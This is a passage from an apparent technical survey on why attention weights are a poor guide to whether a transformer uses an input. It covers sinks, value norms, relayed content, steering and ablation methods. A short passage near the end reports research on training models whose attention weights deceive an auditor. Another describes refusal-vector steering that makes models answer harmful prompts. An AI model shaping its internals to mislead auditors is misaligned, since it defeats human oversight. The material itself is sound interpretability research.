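A sign of a sink is that it receives nearly the same attention when the experimenter swaps or empties its content, as with the empty slots in the vision-language model of Farazi and colleagues. Blocking attention to the position is a poor test because it sends the sink's weight to other positions, as masking A did in the two-token example, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the sink's content. Models that generate text from left to right can become much worse when researchers remove their sinks,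 according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, even though the sink tokens mean little.

### Why softmax attention produces sinks

Ran-Milo proved that for some tasks a softmax model cannot avoid a sink. The proof uses a task in which each text has a beginning-of-text token, a series of ordinary tokens with random content, and one trigger token. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the beginning-of-text token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

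A simplified version of the argument shows where the sink comes from. Write $z_j = W_O v_j$ for the projected value of position $j$. The first position can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1, and its output is zero only if $z_1 \approx 0$. If the second token is an ordinary one, the output there must also be zero:

$$a_{21} z_1 + a_{22} z_2 \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{22} z_2 \approx 0$$

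Either the weight or the projected value must be tiny. The projected value can't be tiny, because the model needs it to compute the average when a trigger appears. So the weight $a_{22}$ is close to 0 and $a_{21}$ is close to 1.

The full theorem covers single-layer models whose worst-case error is close to zero. With high probability, such a model puts nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. The result for models with several layers is weaker and shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task with no attention to the first token. It uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. Small models he trained on the task behaved as the theorems predict.

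Sinks may also appear in models that do not need them. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses a simple model that must output the same vector at every position. Many attention patterns could achieve this, but training can still lead to a sink because of how gradients act on a softmax.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a trained model that create the sink. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the first-position sink to a subnetwork of two blocks and concluded that it depends only on the structure of causal attention, not on meaningful content. In GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's processing of position information, and structure in the matrix that produces the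 keys. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each part is missing from some other models that still have sinks, so the mechanism must vary between architectures.

For someone testing an inserted signal, the differences between architectures matter more than which explanation of sinks is correct. The tester can't use results from one architecture to predict which slots will become sinks in another, so they have to measure the attention to empty slots in the model under test.

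### Heavily attended tokens that do carry meaning

Some attention sinks carry information. The best example comes from diffusion transformers, image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. Their text and image tokens attend to each other in one sequence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, which passes each prompt through a language model that wraps the words in a chat template. The image generator therefore receives five template tokens after the prompt, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

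For the prompt "An apple", image tokens gave 23% of their attention to the template tokens and 2% to the two prompt tokens. Over 553 longer prompts, the template received 19% and the prompt 4.6%. When prompts were around 80 tokens long, they received more total attention than the template, but each template token still received about seven times as much as each prompt token.

The template tokens look like ordinary sinks when they enter the image generator. Li and colleagues replaced them with template tokens from a different prompt, and the image kept its original subject. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used the average with 40 new ones. The median similarity to the original image was 0.99, although a few images changed drastically.

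The template tokens appear to acquire information about the object inside the generator. When Li and colleagues stopped these tokens from attending to the prompt, the apple remained. It disappeared when they stopped the template tokens from attending to the image tokens in at least the first two layers. They concluded that the prompt's meaning passes into the image tokens in the first layer and from there into the template tokens in the second, where later layers can retrieve it.

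Heads that attended strongly to the prompt had little effect on the output in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana", then copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. The model produced a banana after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads, starting with those that attended least to the prompt. It did not produce one when they started with those that attended most.

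They also removed 288 heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects:

| Heads removed | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Those attending most to the prompt | 75.5 |
| Those attending most to the template | 69.6 |
| Chosen at random | 51.3 |

Removing the heads with the most attention to the template did more harm than removing those with the most attention to the prompt, but much less than removing random heads. A large share of attention on the template is therefore a poor sign of a head's importance. The evidence that template tokens store the object's identity comes mainly from the masking experiment, which used a single denoising step of a fast version of the model. Masking also redistributes attention, which may have caused some of the damage.

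Empty slots are complicated to use as a control because a slot that starts with a zero vector can collect information from the positions it attends to, and later layers may then use that information. Heavy attention to such a slot could therefore be important to the output without depending on anything the experimenter put there. Experimenters can test whether the model uses the signal by swapping the slot's initial content. Patching the slot's state in a later layer tests whether the model uses the position.

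### Small or cancelling value vectors

A heavily attended signal adds little to a head's output if its projected value is small, as with BERT's separator token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, plots the attention weights, the sizes of the value vectors and their product side by side for one BERT head. It interprets the pattern as a way for the head to do nothing even though softmax forces its attention weights to sum to one. A large attention mass with a small norm-weighted score indicates this case.

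A value vector can also be too constant to convey anything. According to *Attention Needs to Focus*, the value of the sink token varies much less than the values of other tokens. If a slot supplies nearly the same long vector whatever the experimenter puts in it, it will have a high norm-weighted score, and zeroing its value may change the answer. But the model isn't using the slot's content, and only swapping in different content would reveal this, because the output would stay the same.

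The contributions of different slots or heads can cancel out. Suppose a signal has two slots, each with weight 0.4, whose projected values would add 2 and −2 to the answer's score at full weight. Together the slots receive 80% of the head's attention but contribute 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 to the score. Zeroing either value shifts the score by 0.8, but zeroing both leaves it unchanged. An experimenter who only tested each slot separately would conclude that both mattered and miss the cancellation, so the whole signal is worth ablating too.

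### Head outputs that later layers do not respond to

A head can add a large vector to the residual stream without changing the answer, because the vector's effect depends on later layers. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that test whether a model can detect a concept vector injected into its internal state.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 55 of them in at least 90% of trials and never detected 63. Yet as injection strength increased, attention from the last prompt token to the injected positions, averaged over the heads in each layer, rose for both the most and the least detected concepts. Attention to the beginning-of-text token, a common attention sink, fell, and the shift lasted for several layers.

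This dose-response pattern showed only that the injection had changed the attention, although such a pattern would usually be good evidence that a signal matters. The difference in detection seems to arise largely in the feed-forward layers. Ablating the attention part of any one layer after the injection had little effect, but ablating the feed-forward part of layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. The researchers also found features that push the model towards answering "No" and that an injection normally suppresses. Resetting fewer than 200 of these features to their values without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

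An injected concept that the model doesn't detect can still affect other parts of its output. With the "Mirrors" vector injected, the model denied noticing anything but went on to mention the limits of self-perception. The injection may have influenced the wording of the reply without affecting the yes-or-no report, so any claim that a signal is unused has to specify the outcome being measured.

The attention result is limited because averaging over heads can hide the ones that matter. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked three smaller models which position, if any, had changed. In each model they found 32 "gate" heads that affect whether it reports a position, and one or two "router" heads that help select the position.

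In the gate heads, attention did differ between effective and ineffective signals. For concepts that the models located accurately, the attention score at the token just after the injection rose 1.76 to 5.31 times as much as for concepts they located poorly. The injected changes differed much less in size. In the keys, for example, the main component of the change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the accurately located concepts. This suggests that the similar averages in Gemma3-27B do not rule out informative differences in a few heads, although Zou and colleagues chose the gate heads because the heads' outputs affected the reports, and the task differs from the one in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

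Zou and colleagues also showed that a head can supply the right information without the model reporting it. They reset the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection, but gave the router heads outputs from a run with one. The models answered "none" much more often than in an ordinary run with an injection. In another test, they split each gate head's response to the injected values into components. Removing the five largest components reduced position reports almost as much as removing the whole response. Removing all the others lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points, although those components made up a substantial share of the head's output.

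This mechanism shows up as a change in a head's output, or in what a probe can decode from the residual stream, with no matching change in the model's behaviour. Norm-weighted attention doesn't reveal the mechanism, because the vector the head adds may be large.

### Unusual wording that attracts attention

Santana and Vico gave Qwen3.5-4B a tool that always failed, and separated attention from effect by using the same words in a different order. Each of the 50 tasks ran in six conditions, one with no message and five with different messages.

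Two technical messages suggested a permissions problem and invited the model to try another approach, one as a system notice and one in the first person. The other three were the friendly first-person message, its impersonal rewording and its scrambled version.

| Message | Words | Attention | Attention per 10 words | Abandoned tasks | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 8% | 33.2 |
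| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 0.10 | 8% | 33.4 |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 0.10 | 12% | 32.7 |
| Friendly, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 0.12 | 36% | 26.7 |
| Friendly, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 0.11 | 14% | 31.0 |
| Friendly, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 0.15 | 8% | 33.3 |

The scrambled message received 28% more attention than the coherent original but had no measurable effect on behaviour. The two messages contain exactly the same words, so neither length nor vocabulary explains the difference.

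Santana and Vico attribute the ordering of all five messages to "lexical surprise", or how unusual the wording is. Length is a simpler explanation for most of the ordering. The attention figures must be totals over each message, since dozens of tokens cannot each receive a weight of 0.4, and totals tend to grow with the number of words. Among the four coherent messages, longer ones always receive more attention, and attention per word is nearly constant. Only the comparison between the scrambled message and its original gives clear evidence that unusual wording attracts attention.

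They also state that the amount of attention is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the effect on behaviour. The scrambled message shows that it is not sufficient. To show that it is not necessary, they would need a message that received little attention and still changed behaviour. They had none, because the only effective message ranked third of five in attention, well above both technical messages. The technical messages had no effect, but this doesn't show whether attention is necessary either, because neither message gave the option of stopping. A short message such as "You can stop if you want" would be a better test, since it would probably receive less attention while still giving permission.

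Santana and Vico measured attention only in the last full-attention layer of Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over its heads. This hybrid model has 8 such layers, and its other 24 use linear attention, which takes less computation and has no ordinary softmax weights. The message could have affected the model through any layer they didn't measure. A head in an earlier layer might have responded much more strongly to the coherent message, just as the gate heads of Zou and colleagues responded differently to different concepts. The experiment therefore shows that attention in one layer failed to predict the effect, which is enough to rule out that layer's average attention as a measure of use.

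The sign of this mechanism is that attention stays high, or even rises, when an experimenter scrambles a message so that it keeps its words but loses its meaning. This control is easy to run with any inserted text.

### Inferring use from attention bands

These mechanisms affect the interpretation of real systems such as *FlashMem* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds a small module to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. When the model's attention becomes unusually diffuse, the module condenses the earlier context into eight memory vectors and inserts them into the input.

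To see whether the model used these memories, Hou and colleagues plotted its attention on one coding problem, inserting memory vectors at fixed intervals to make the pattern clearer. The plot had five vertical bands, each at a point where they had inserted memory, because later positions kept attending to it. Without the memories, attention was more diffuse and the model referred to variables that did not exist. They concluded that the model actively uses the memories.

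We would expect the bands if the model used the memories, but sinks would produce them too. A vector might also attract attention simply because it differs from every ordinary word. The plot has no comparison with empty slots or with memories from another problem, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Task performance is better evidence. With FlashMem, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on KodCode, a set of programming problems, rose from 22.9% to 50.2%. To check whether the training data alone could explain the gain, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same worked solutions. Accuracy was 38.6% when they trained all the parameters and 32.2% when they trained only a small addition to one layer. The differences were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the original model scored 65.1%, the two fine-tuned versions scored 67.8% and 67.0%, and the model with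 FlashMem scored 70.1%.

These comparisons suggest that the mechanism as a whole is useful, but they don't show how much of the benefit depends on the content of the memories. Another ablation varied the depth of the memory module from one layer to six, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points on both sets of problems. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that one layer is enough to produce good memories, but the result would look the same if the exact content of the memories made little difference. No reported test keeps the memory slots but empties them or fills them with memories from another problem.

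Hou and colleagues also measured attention entropy, which is high when attention is spread widely and low when it is concentrated. Over the ten tokens after an insertion, entropy was lower than in the original model at the same positions in 76.5% of cases, by 0.215 on average. They interpret the fall as greater certainty, but a new sink can also lower entropy without providing any information. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions has an entropy of 4.61, and adding one empty slot that takes 13% of the attention reduces this to 4.39, a fall about as large as the reported average. Hou and colleagues exclude known sinks such as the first token from the calculation, but a memory slot that had become a sink would still count unless they excluded it too. Repeating the measurement with zero vectors in the slots would show how much of the fall comes from the memories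 themselves.

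## Why a signal can receive little attention and have a large effect

Low attention to a signal is weak evidence that the model did not use it. The signal may have a large value vector, so that even a small attention weight has a large effect. Other positions may have copied its content earlier, and the model can then read it from them. A few heads may attend strongly to the signal even when the average across heads is low. If the experimenter added the signal at the position where the model answers, it can affect the answer without any attention.

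### A small weight on a large value vector

In the two-token example, B received 10% of the attention but supplied 85% of the score. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, extend this kind of share from single scores to whole vectors. With $z_j = W_O v_j$ as the projected value of position $j$ and $o_i$ as the head's output, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert z_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(z_j, o_i)$$

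Like attention weights, contribution weights sum to 1 over the visible positions, but they can be negative. An attention weight of 0.05 gives a contribution weight of 0.36 if the projected value is eight times as long as the output and the cosine between them is 0.9.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well each factor predicts the full product in Llama-3.1-8B, measuring contributions against the combined output of all heads in a layer. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 44.9% of the variance. The weight times the vector's length explained 57.9%, and the weight times the cosine explained 83.4%. Direction therefore mattered more than length, but norm-weighted attention leaves direction out. With the first token included, the attention weight alone explained only 5.5%.

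These percentages measure agreement with a formula, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ran an ablation. They set the projected values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, leaving attention sinks in place, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In all four models, removing the tokens with the largest contribution weights did more damage than removing those with the largest attention weights. Contribution weights can still understate a signal's effect, because they compare its vector with the layer's output and not with the answer. A small vector at right angles to most of that output can still shift the answer if it points towards the answer's unembedding vector.

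### Content copied into other positions

Attention moves content between positions in every layer, so a signal's content can reach the final position through other tokens. Suppose a text has four positions: a beginning-of-text token, a signal, a middle token and the final position, where the model answers. The table shows the amount of the signal's content in the residual stream at each position. This amount starts at $s$ for the signal and at 0 elsewhere, and each layer adds the attention-weighted sum of the amounts at the positions attended to.

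| Position | Attention in layer 1 | Content after layer 1 | Attention in layer 2 | Content after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | itself 1 | 0 | itself 1 | 0 |
| Signal | beginning 1 | $s$ | beginning 1 | $s$ |
| Middle | signal 0.5, beginning 0.5 | $0.5s$ | beginning 1 | $0.5s$ |
| Final | beginning 1 | 0 | middle 0.8, beginning 0.2 | $0.4s$ |

The final position ends with 0.8 × 0.5 × $s$ = 0.4$s$. If each unit of this content adds 10 to the answer's score, changing $s$ from 0 to 1 raises the score by 4, even though the final position gives the signal zero attention in both layers. In practice, such exact zeros come from masking, and masking the final position's attention to the signal would not change the signal's effect in this example.

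Attention rollout does detect the route. It assigns a fixed share of one half to the residual stream, so it gives the signal 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The measured effect also depends on the layer of the intervention. Replacing the signal's state before layer 1 changes the answer, but replacing it after layer 1 does not, because the middle token already holds a copy.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. Even so, a learned linear map could identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. A vector in a late layer can therefore depend mostly on other tokens even when its original token is still identifiable.

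Models that generate text also pass content along in this way. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that when a word is split into several tokens, the middle tokens relay information about the first token to the last. When all the middle positions were corrupted at once in layer 2, a score for how well the model assembles the word fell by 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words.

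The relay can also determine where later heads attend. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports tests in which a model had to repeat a name from its prompt. The researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but left every other connection in place. In two of five prompt templates, the late layers then attended much less to the name, and the model failed to repeat it. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in one or two layers was enough to supply the missing information. So even when the final position attends to a signal, the attention weight on that signal may depend on earlier copying that the weight does not measure.

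### Direct and indirect routes in vision-language models

The clearest tests block the direct connection and look at what remains. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image and a request were safe together. Some prompts came in pairs that differed in one word. For a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, one prompt asked "Can I stand behind the railing?" and the other replaced "behind" with "beyond".

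Blocking the final token from attending to the changed word in every layer left at least 92% of the gap between the models' safe-or-unsafe scores for the two prompts. Activation patching showed that the information behind the verdict was at the changed word's own position in the early layers, in the text after it in the middle layers, and at the final token from a later layer on. All the attention from the final token to the changed word could thus be nearly irrelevant, even though changing that word reversed the correct answer.

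The order of a prompt can determine which routes information can take to the answer. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the image in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items did not change when the question came after the image, but it fell by 9.6 percentage points when the question came first. Question tokens can attend to the image and pass its content on only if they come after it. With the question last, the model answered only 58.8% of items correctly, so the unchanged accuracy is less informative than it would be for a model that did well on the task.

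*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the LLaVA models, found a similar sequence, in which image content moves first into the question tokens and from there to the last position. After such a transfer, the image positions can become almost redundant. In *VisiPruner* (2025), removing every image token from layer 26 onwards changed accuracy on a set of questions about images only from 61.95% to 61.91%. Attention to the image in those last layers would be a very poor guide to how much the answer depended on the image.

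Some visual information reaches the answer without passing through the text tokens. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image while replacing the states of all the text tokens with states from a run on a different image. When the question was about how two objects were placed, 98% of answers on synthetic images and 91% on natural ones followed the substituted states. When it was about what an object was, 0% and 3% did. Adding a list of allowed answers to the prompt made object recognition depend more on the text tokens' states.

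Salazar and colleagues also found that blocking the direct route could activate the indirect one. The model kept its accuracy on object recognition after they cut the direct connection, even though it normally used that connection. If blocking a connection has no effect, the model may not have been using it, or it may have switched to a backup. Patching avoids this ambiguity because it leaves the attention connections in place, and Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues still found the verdict in the text after the changed word when they used it. Under either explanation, a test that removes the final position's attention to a signal doesn't remove the signal itself.

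### Important heads hidden in an average

Averaging attention over heads is most misleading when the model's behaviour depends heavily on a few of them, as it did in the safety experiment. Blocking 20 top-ranked heads removed 33 to 59% of the gap between the safe and unsafe verdicts, while blocking 20 random heads removed 2 to 9%. Each of the three models has hundreds of heads, so a plain average would dilute the attention weights of these 20. AT2's learned coefficients reduce this problem.

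One shortcut for finding the important heads is to pick those that attend most to the signal. *Deneb-Vritra* tested this shortcut in Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options. Each option has a marker token, a name and a one-sentence description, and the model reads a score from each marker. The researchers moved every name onto another option's description and counted how often the model followed the name instead of the description. A version they had fine-tuned followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions.

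Averaged over all heads and layers, only 5 to 6% of a marker's attention went to its own name. But blocking that attention in layers 14 to 17 of 28 sharply reduced how often the model followed the name, to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%, so the blocking had not simply damaged the model.

The evidence that attention was a fair guide to layers comes from 13 windows of four layers. Across these windows, the attention from markers to their names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. The windows overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent comparisons. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention and the effect of ablation was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.11.

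The gap between attention and effect can be wide in the heads with the largest effects. Effect here means the fall in the name's lead over the correct description, which averaged 7.5 logits on the 80 questions used for ranking.

| Head | Attention from markers to own names | Fall in the name's lead when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 3 | 71.8% | 3.81 |
| Layer 15, head 4 | 0.0% | 3.70 |
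| Layer 0, head 5 | 0.0% | 2.62 |
| Layer 12, head 8 | 0.4% | 2.37 |
| Layer 13, head 4 | 51.3% | 2.18 |

Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, 16 gave at most 2.4% of their attention to the names. The head that attended most to the names gave them 74.8% of its attention but was not among the 20.

Part of the mismatch arises because the attention figure covers only what the markers attend to, while the ablation replaces a head's output at every position. A head in layer 0 could therefore matter by processing the name's own tokens before any marker attends to them. A head in layer 15 could change a marker's query in layer 16 and so affect what the marker attends to there. Both heads would contribute to the use of the name without attending from the marker to the name. The near-zero correlation shows that attention from markers to names can't be used to identify the important heads, but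 the blocking experiment showed that attention to names does matter.

In Laya, the effect was spread across many heads. The ten with the largest effects accounted for 29% of the summed positive effect of all heads, and ablating any one of them changed the model's choice on at most 8.8% of questions, which could be noise with a sample of 80. Neither the heads' average attention nor the strongest single head would therefore have described the effect well. These results come from synthetic questions and one encoder, a type of model in which positions can attend to both earlier and later text.

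### What one head can show

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports a mismatch between attention and effect in a much smaller model, which has two layers of four heads each. The model classifies elliptic curves, which are defined by a type of cubic equation, as rank 0 or rank 1, meaning that they have finitely or infinitely many points with rational coordinates. Its input is the sequence of the curve's Frobenius traces $a_1$ to $a_{128}$. For most primes $p$, the trace $a_p$ reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo $p$. A classification token collects the information for the answer, and accuracy exceeds 99%.

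Konda copied the state at one input position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve, and measured what fraction of the score difference this transferred. Averaged over 200 pairs, the fraction was largest for $a_{31}$, at 0.034. In the one head that Konda tabulates, the attention weight from the classification token to $a_{31}$ was below 0.01. The largest weight among the inputs listed was 0.101, for $a_{11}$, but copying the state at $a_{11}$ had an effect below 0.01.

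This shows that the attention in that head does not rank the inputs by their effect, but not that the model as a whole gave $a_{31}$ little attention. The other seven heads might have attended to it more, or other positions might have copied its content first. Konda reports that $a_{11}$ and $a_{13}$ received the most attention across the layers, but the total for $a_{31}$ could still be well above the figure for one head. That figure is not especially low either, since an even spread over the 128 inputs and the classification token would give each position 1/129, or 0.0078.

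The small effect of $a_{11}$ doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored it either. The traces obey a multiplication rule, with $a_{22} = a_2 a_{11}$ and $a_{33} = a_3 a_{11}$, so nine other inputs in the sequence repeat information about $a_{11}$, while only three repeat information about $a_{31}$. If the model uses these inputs, patching one position at a time would understate the importance of $a_{11}$ more than that of $a_{31}$. A fair comparison would add up attention over all eight heads and patch each prime together with its multiples.

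### Signals added at the reading position

A steering vector can reach the output without any position attending to it. If an experimenter adds it to the residual stream at the final position, the feed-forward layers and the unembedding step receive it directly. The vector can also change what attention heads transmit without changing their attention weights.

Steering often adds the same vector to every position. Let $r$ be that vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Leaving out rescaling, a head with unchanged weights then produces

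$$o_i' = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_V (x_j + \alpha r) = o_i + \alpha W_O W_V r$$

because the weights sum to 1. The extra term is the same for any attention pattern. Wherever the head attends, it finds the steering vector there.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested how much of steering's effect arises in this way. They used a refusal vector, which can make a model refuse harmless requests or, with its sign reversed, answer harmful ones. At each step of the reply, they ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights. They then ran it on the same text with steering but kept the saved weights, so the vector couldn't change where any head attended. In a separate test, they fixed the value vectors instead.

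The table gives the percentage of 100 prompts that each model answered instead of refusing. The goal of the steering was to make the models answer harmful prompts and refuse harmless ones.

| Model and prompts | Normal steering | Attention weights fixed | Value vectors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, harmful | 80% | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B, harmful | 83% | 70% | 33% |
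| Gemma 2 2B, harmless | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmless | 3% | 14% | 99% |
| Qwen 3 8B, harmless | 2% | 7% | 49% |

Fixing the attention weights changed the result by 8.8 percentage points on average, compared with 64.0 for fixing the values. Most of the steering effect therefore remained with the original attention patterns. Comparing attention maps with and without steering would have shown only the part of the mechanism that contributed less.

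Fixing the values blocks both the steering vector and any changes it caused in earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues separated the two by subtracting only the vector from the input to each head's value calculation, which changed the result by 47.0 points on average. Subtracting it from the input to the feed-forward layers changed the result by 45.2 points. These figures are not shares of a total, because each subtraction also affects what later layers receive.

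The finding covers one concept in three models, and its explanation depends partly on the vector being added at every position. When a vector is injected only at an earlier position, the attention weights determine how much of it reaches the final position. Zou and colleagues injected concepts this way, and attention in the gate heads did respond to them.

### Small contributions and close decisions

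A small contribution can change a model's answer if the top two answers already have similar scores. Suppose the score for "yes" is 0.1 below the score for "no". A signal that would add 10 to the "yes" score at full attention adds 0.2 when it receives 2% of a head's attention. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "yes" rises from 47.5% to 52.5%, and a model that always picks the most likely answer switches from "no" to "yes". If "yes" had started 5 points behind, the same signal would have raised its probability from 0.7% to 0.8%, and the answer would have stayed "no".

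Laya's results show the same dependence on the starting margin. Ablating the most influential head reduced the name's lead by 3.81 logits on average, about half the mean lead, but lowered the rate of following the name by only 8.8 percentage points. The lead had a standard deviation of 18 logits across questions, so a 3.81-logit shift would have reversed the choice mainly where the two options were already close. The attention weight does not reflect this margin, so two signals with the same weights and values can have very different effects on the final answer if one appears in a prompt where the options are nearly tied.

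## How to test attention by changing it

Attention weights from an ordinary run don't show what would have happened if the model had attended elsewhere. To find out, an experimenter can overwrite the weights, or the scores they are computed from, and let the rest of the model run as usual. This tests whether the weights matter to the output, but not whether the signal's content does, because the content stays the same.

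### Five operations

There are five common ways to change attention. The last column of the table shows what each does to the two-token example. In that example, token A has weight 0.9 and would add 0.1 to the answer's score at full weight, and token B has weight 0.1 and would add 5, so the score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59.

| Operation | Question it answers | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the weights among positions | Does it matter which position gets which weight? | 4.51 |
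| Search for very different weights that give the same output | Could other weights have produced this output? | 0.59 (no other weights work here) |
| Mask A before the softmax | What happens if the head can't attend to A? | 5.0 |
| Set A's weight to zero after the softmax | How much does A add directly? | 0.50 |
| Add a bias of 1 to A's attention score | What happens if A gets more attention? | 0.29 |

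Setting a weight to zero after the softmax has the same effect on the head as zeroing the value vector. If that weight was 0.9, the remaining weights sum to 0.1, whereas in an ordinary run the weights always sum to 1.

In the last row, more attention to A lowers the score even though A's contribution is positive. The bias raises A's weight from 0.90 to 0.96, which adds 0.006 to the score, but it also lowers B's weight from 0.10 to 0.04, which subtracts 0.30.

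Masking a slot can change the score even when the slot holds nothing the model can use. Suppose a slot with a zero value vector receives half of a head's attention, and the other positions together contribute 2 to the score. Masking the slot doubles their weights and raises the score to 4. Conversely, if two slots hold the same content, swapping their weights changes nothing, even if the answer depends entirely on that content.

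### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Several of these operations became prominent in a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Most of the evidence came from small text classifiers built on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The LSTM produced a vector for each word, a single attention layer averaged these vectors, and the classifier based its answer on the average.

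Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To test the agreement, they compared the weights with the gradient for each word. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes with an LSTM, and from 0.48 to 0.84 when they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processed each word separately.

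To test the second property, they permuted the attention weights and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals. One negative film review scored 0.01, where 1 is fully positive, and the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Permuting the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. The search found weights that highlighted "was" and still gave a score of 0.01.

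In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, published the same year, Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weights of trained models to zero. According to Kadem and Zheng, removing high-attention words often had little effect, while removing low-attention words sometimes did severe damage.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search. The component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so the model would never produce the weights substituted from outside. The search also had few constraints. It started afresh for every review, and an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so it could adjust 179 weights to match a single number.

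They then ran four tests of their own. In the first, they forced the attention to be uniform and retrained the classifier. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. The classifier hardly needed attention on those datasets, so they could not be used to test whether attention explained anything. In the second, they retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention varied by chance. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes in a set of medical records, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

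The third test imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a simpler model that processed each word without its context. If the weights reflect the importance of words, they should help this model too. In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an "adversary", a complete model trained to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They also imposed the adversary's attention weights on the simpler model. The table shows F1 scores.

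| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

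The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights carried information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse on three datasets but just as good on the fourth, so the case against alternative weights is strong but incomplete. The adversary's attention was also less extreme than the attention Jain and Wallace found by searching.

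Alternative attention weights seem harder to find when the output is more complex. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get the attention weights to differ.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) also changed the training, to produce models whose attention weights could mislead an auditor. The objection to pasted weights doesn't apply here, because the model computes the misleading weights itself. Low attention to a signal is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it if whoever trained the model had a reason to make its attention look a certain way.

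According to Kadem and Zheng, the dispute led to a distinction between plausible explanations, which match what people expect, and faithful ones, which correctly predict the effect of removing part of the model. They say Jacovi and Goldberg turned faithfulness into testable criteria in 2020. Removing the parts an explanation marks as important should do substantial damage, and removing the other parts should do little.

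### Which arguments apply to current language models

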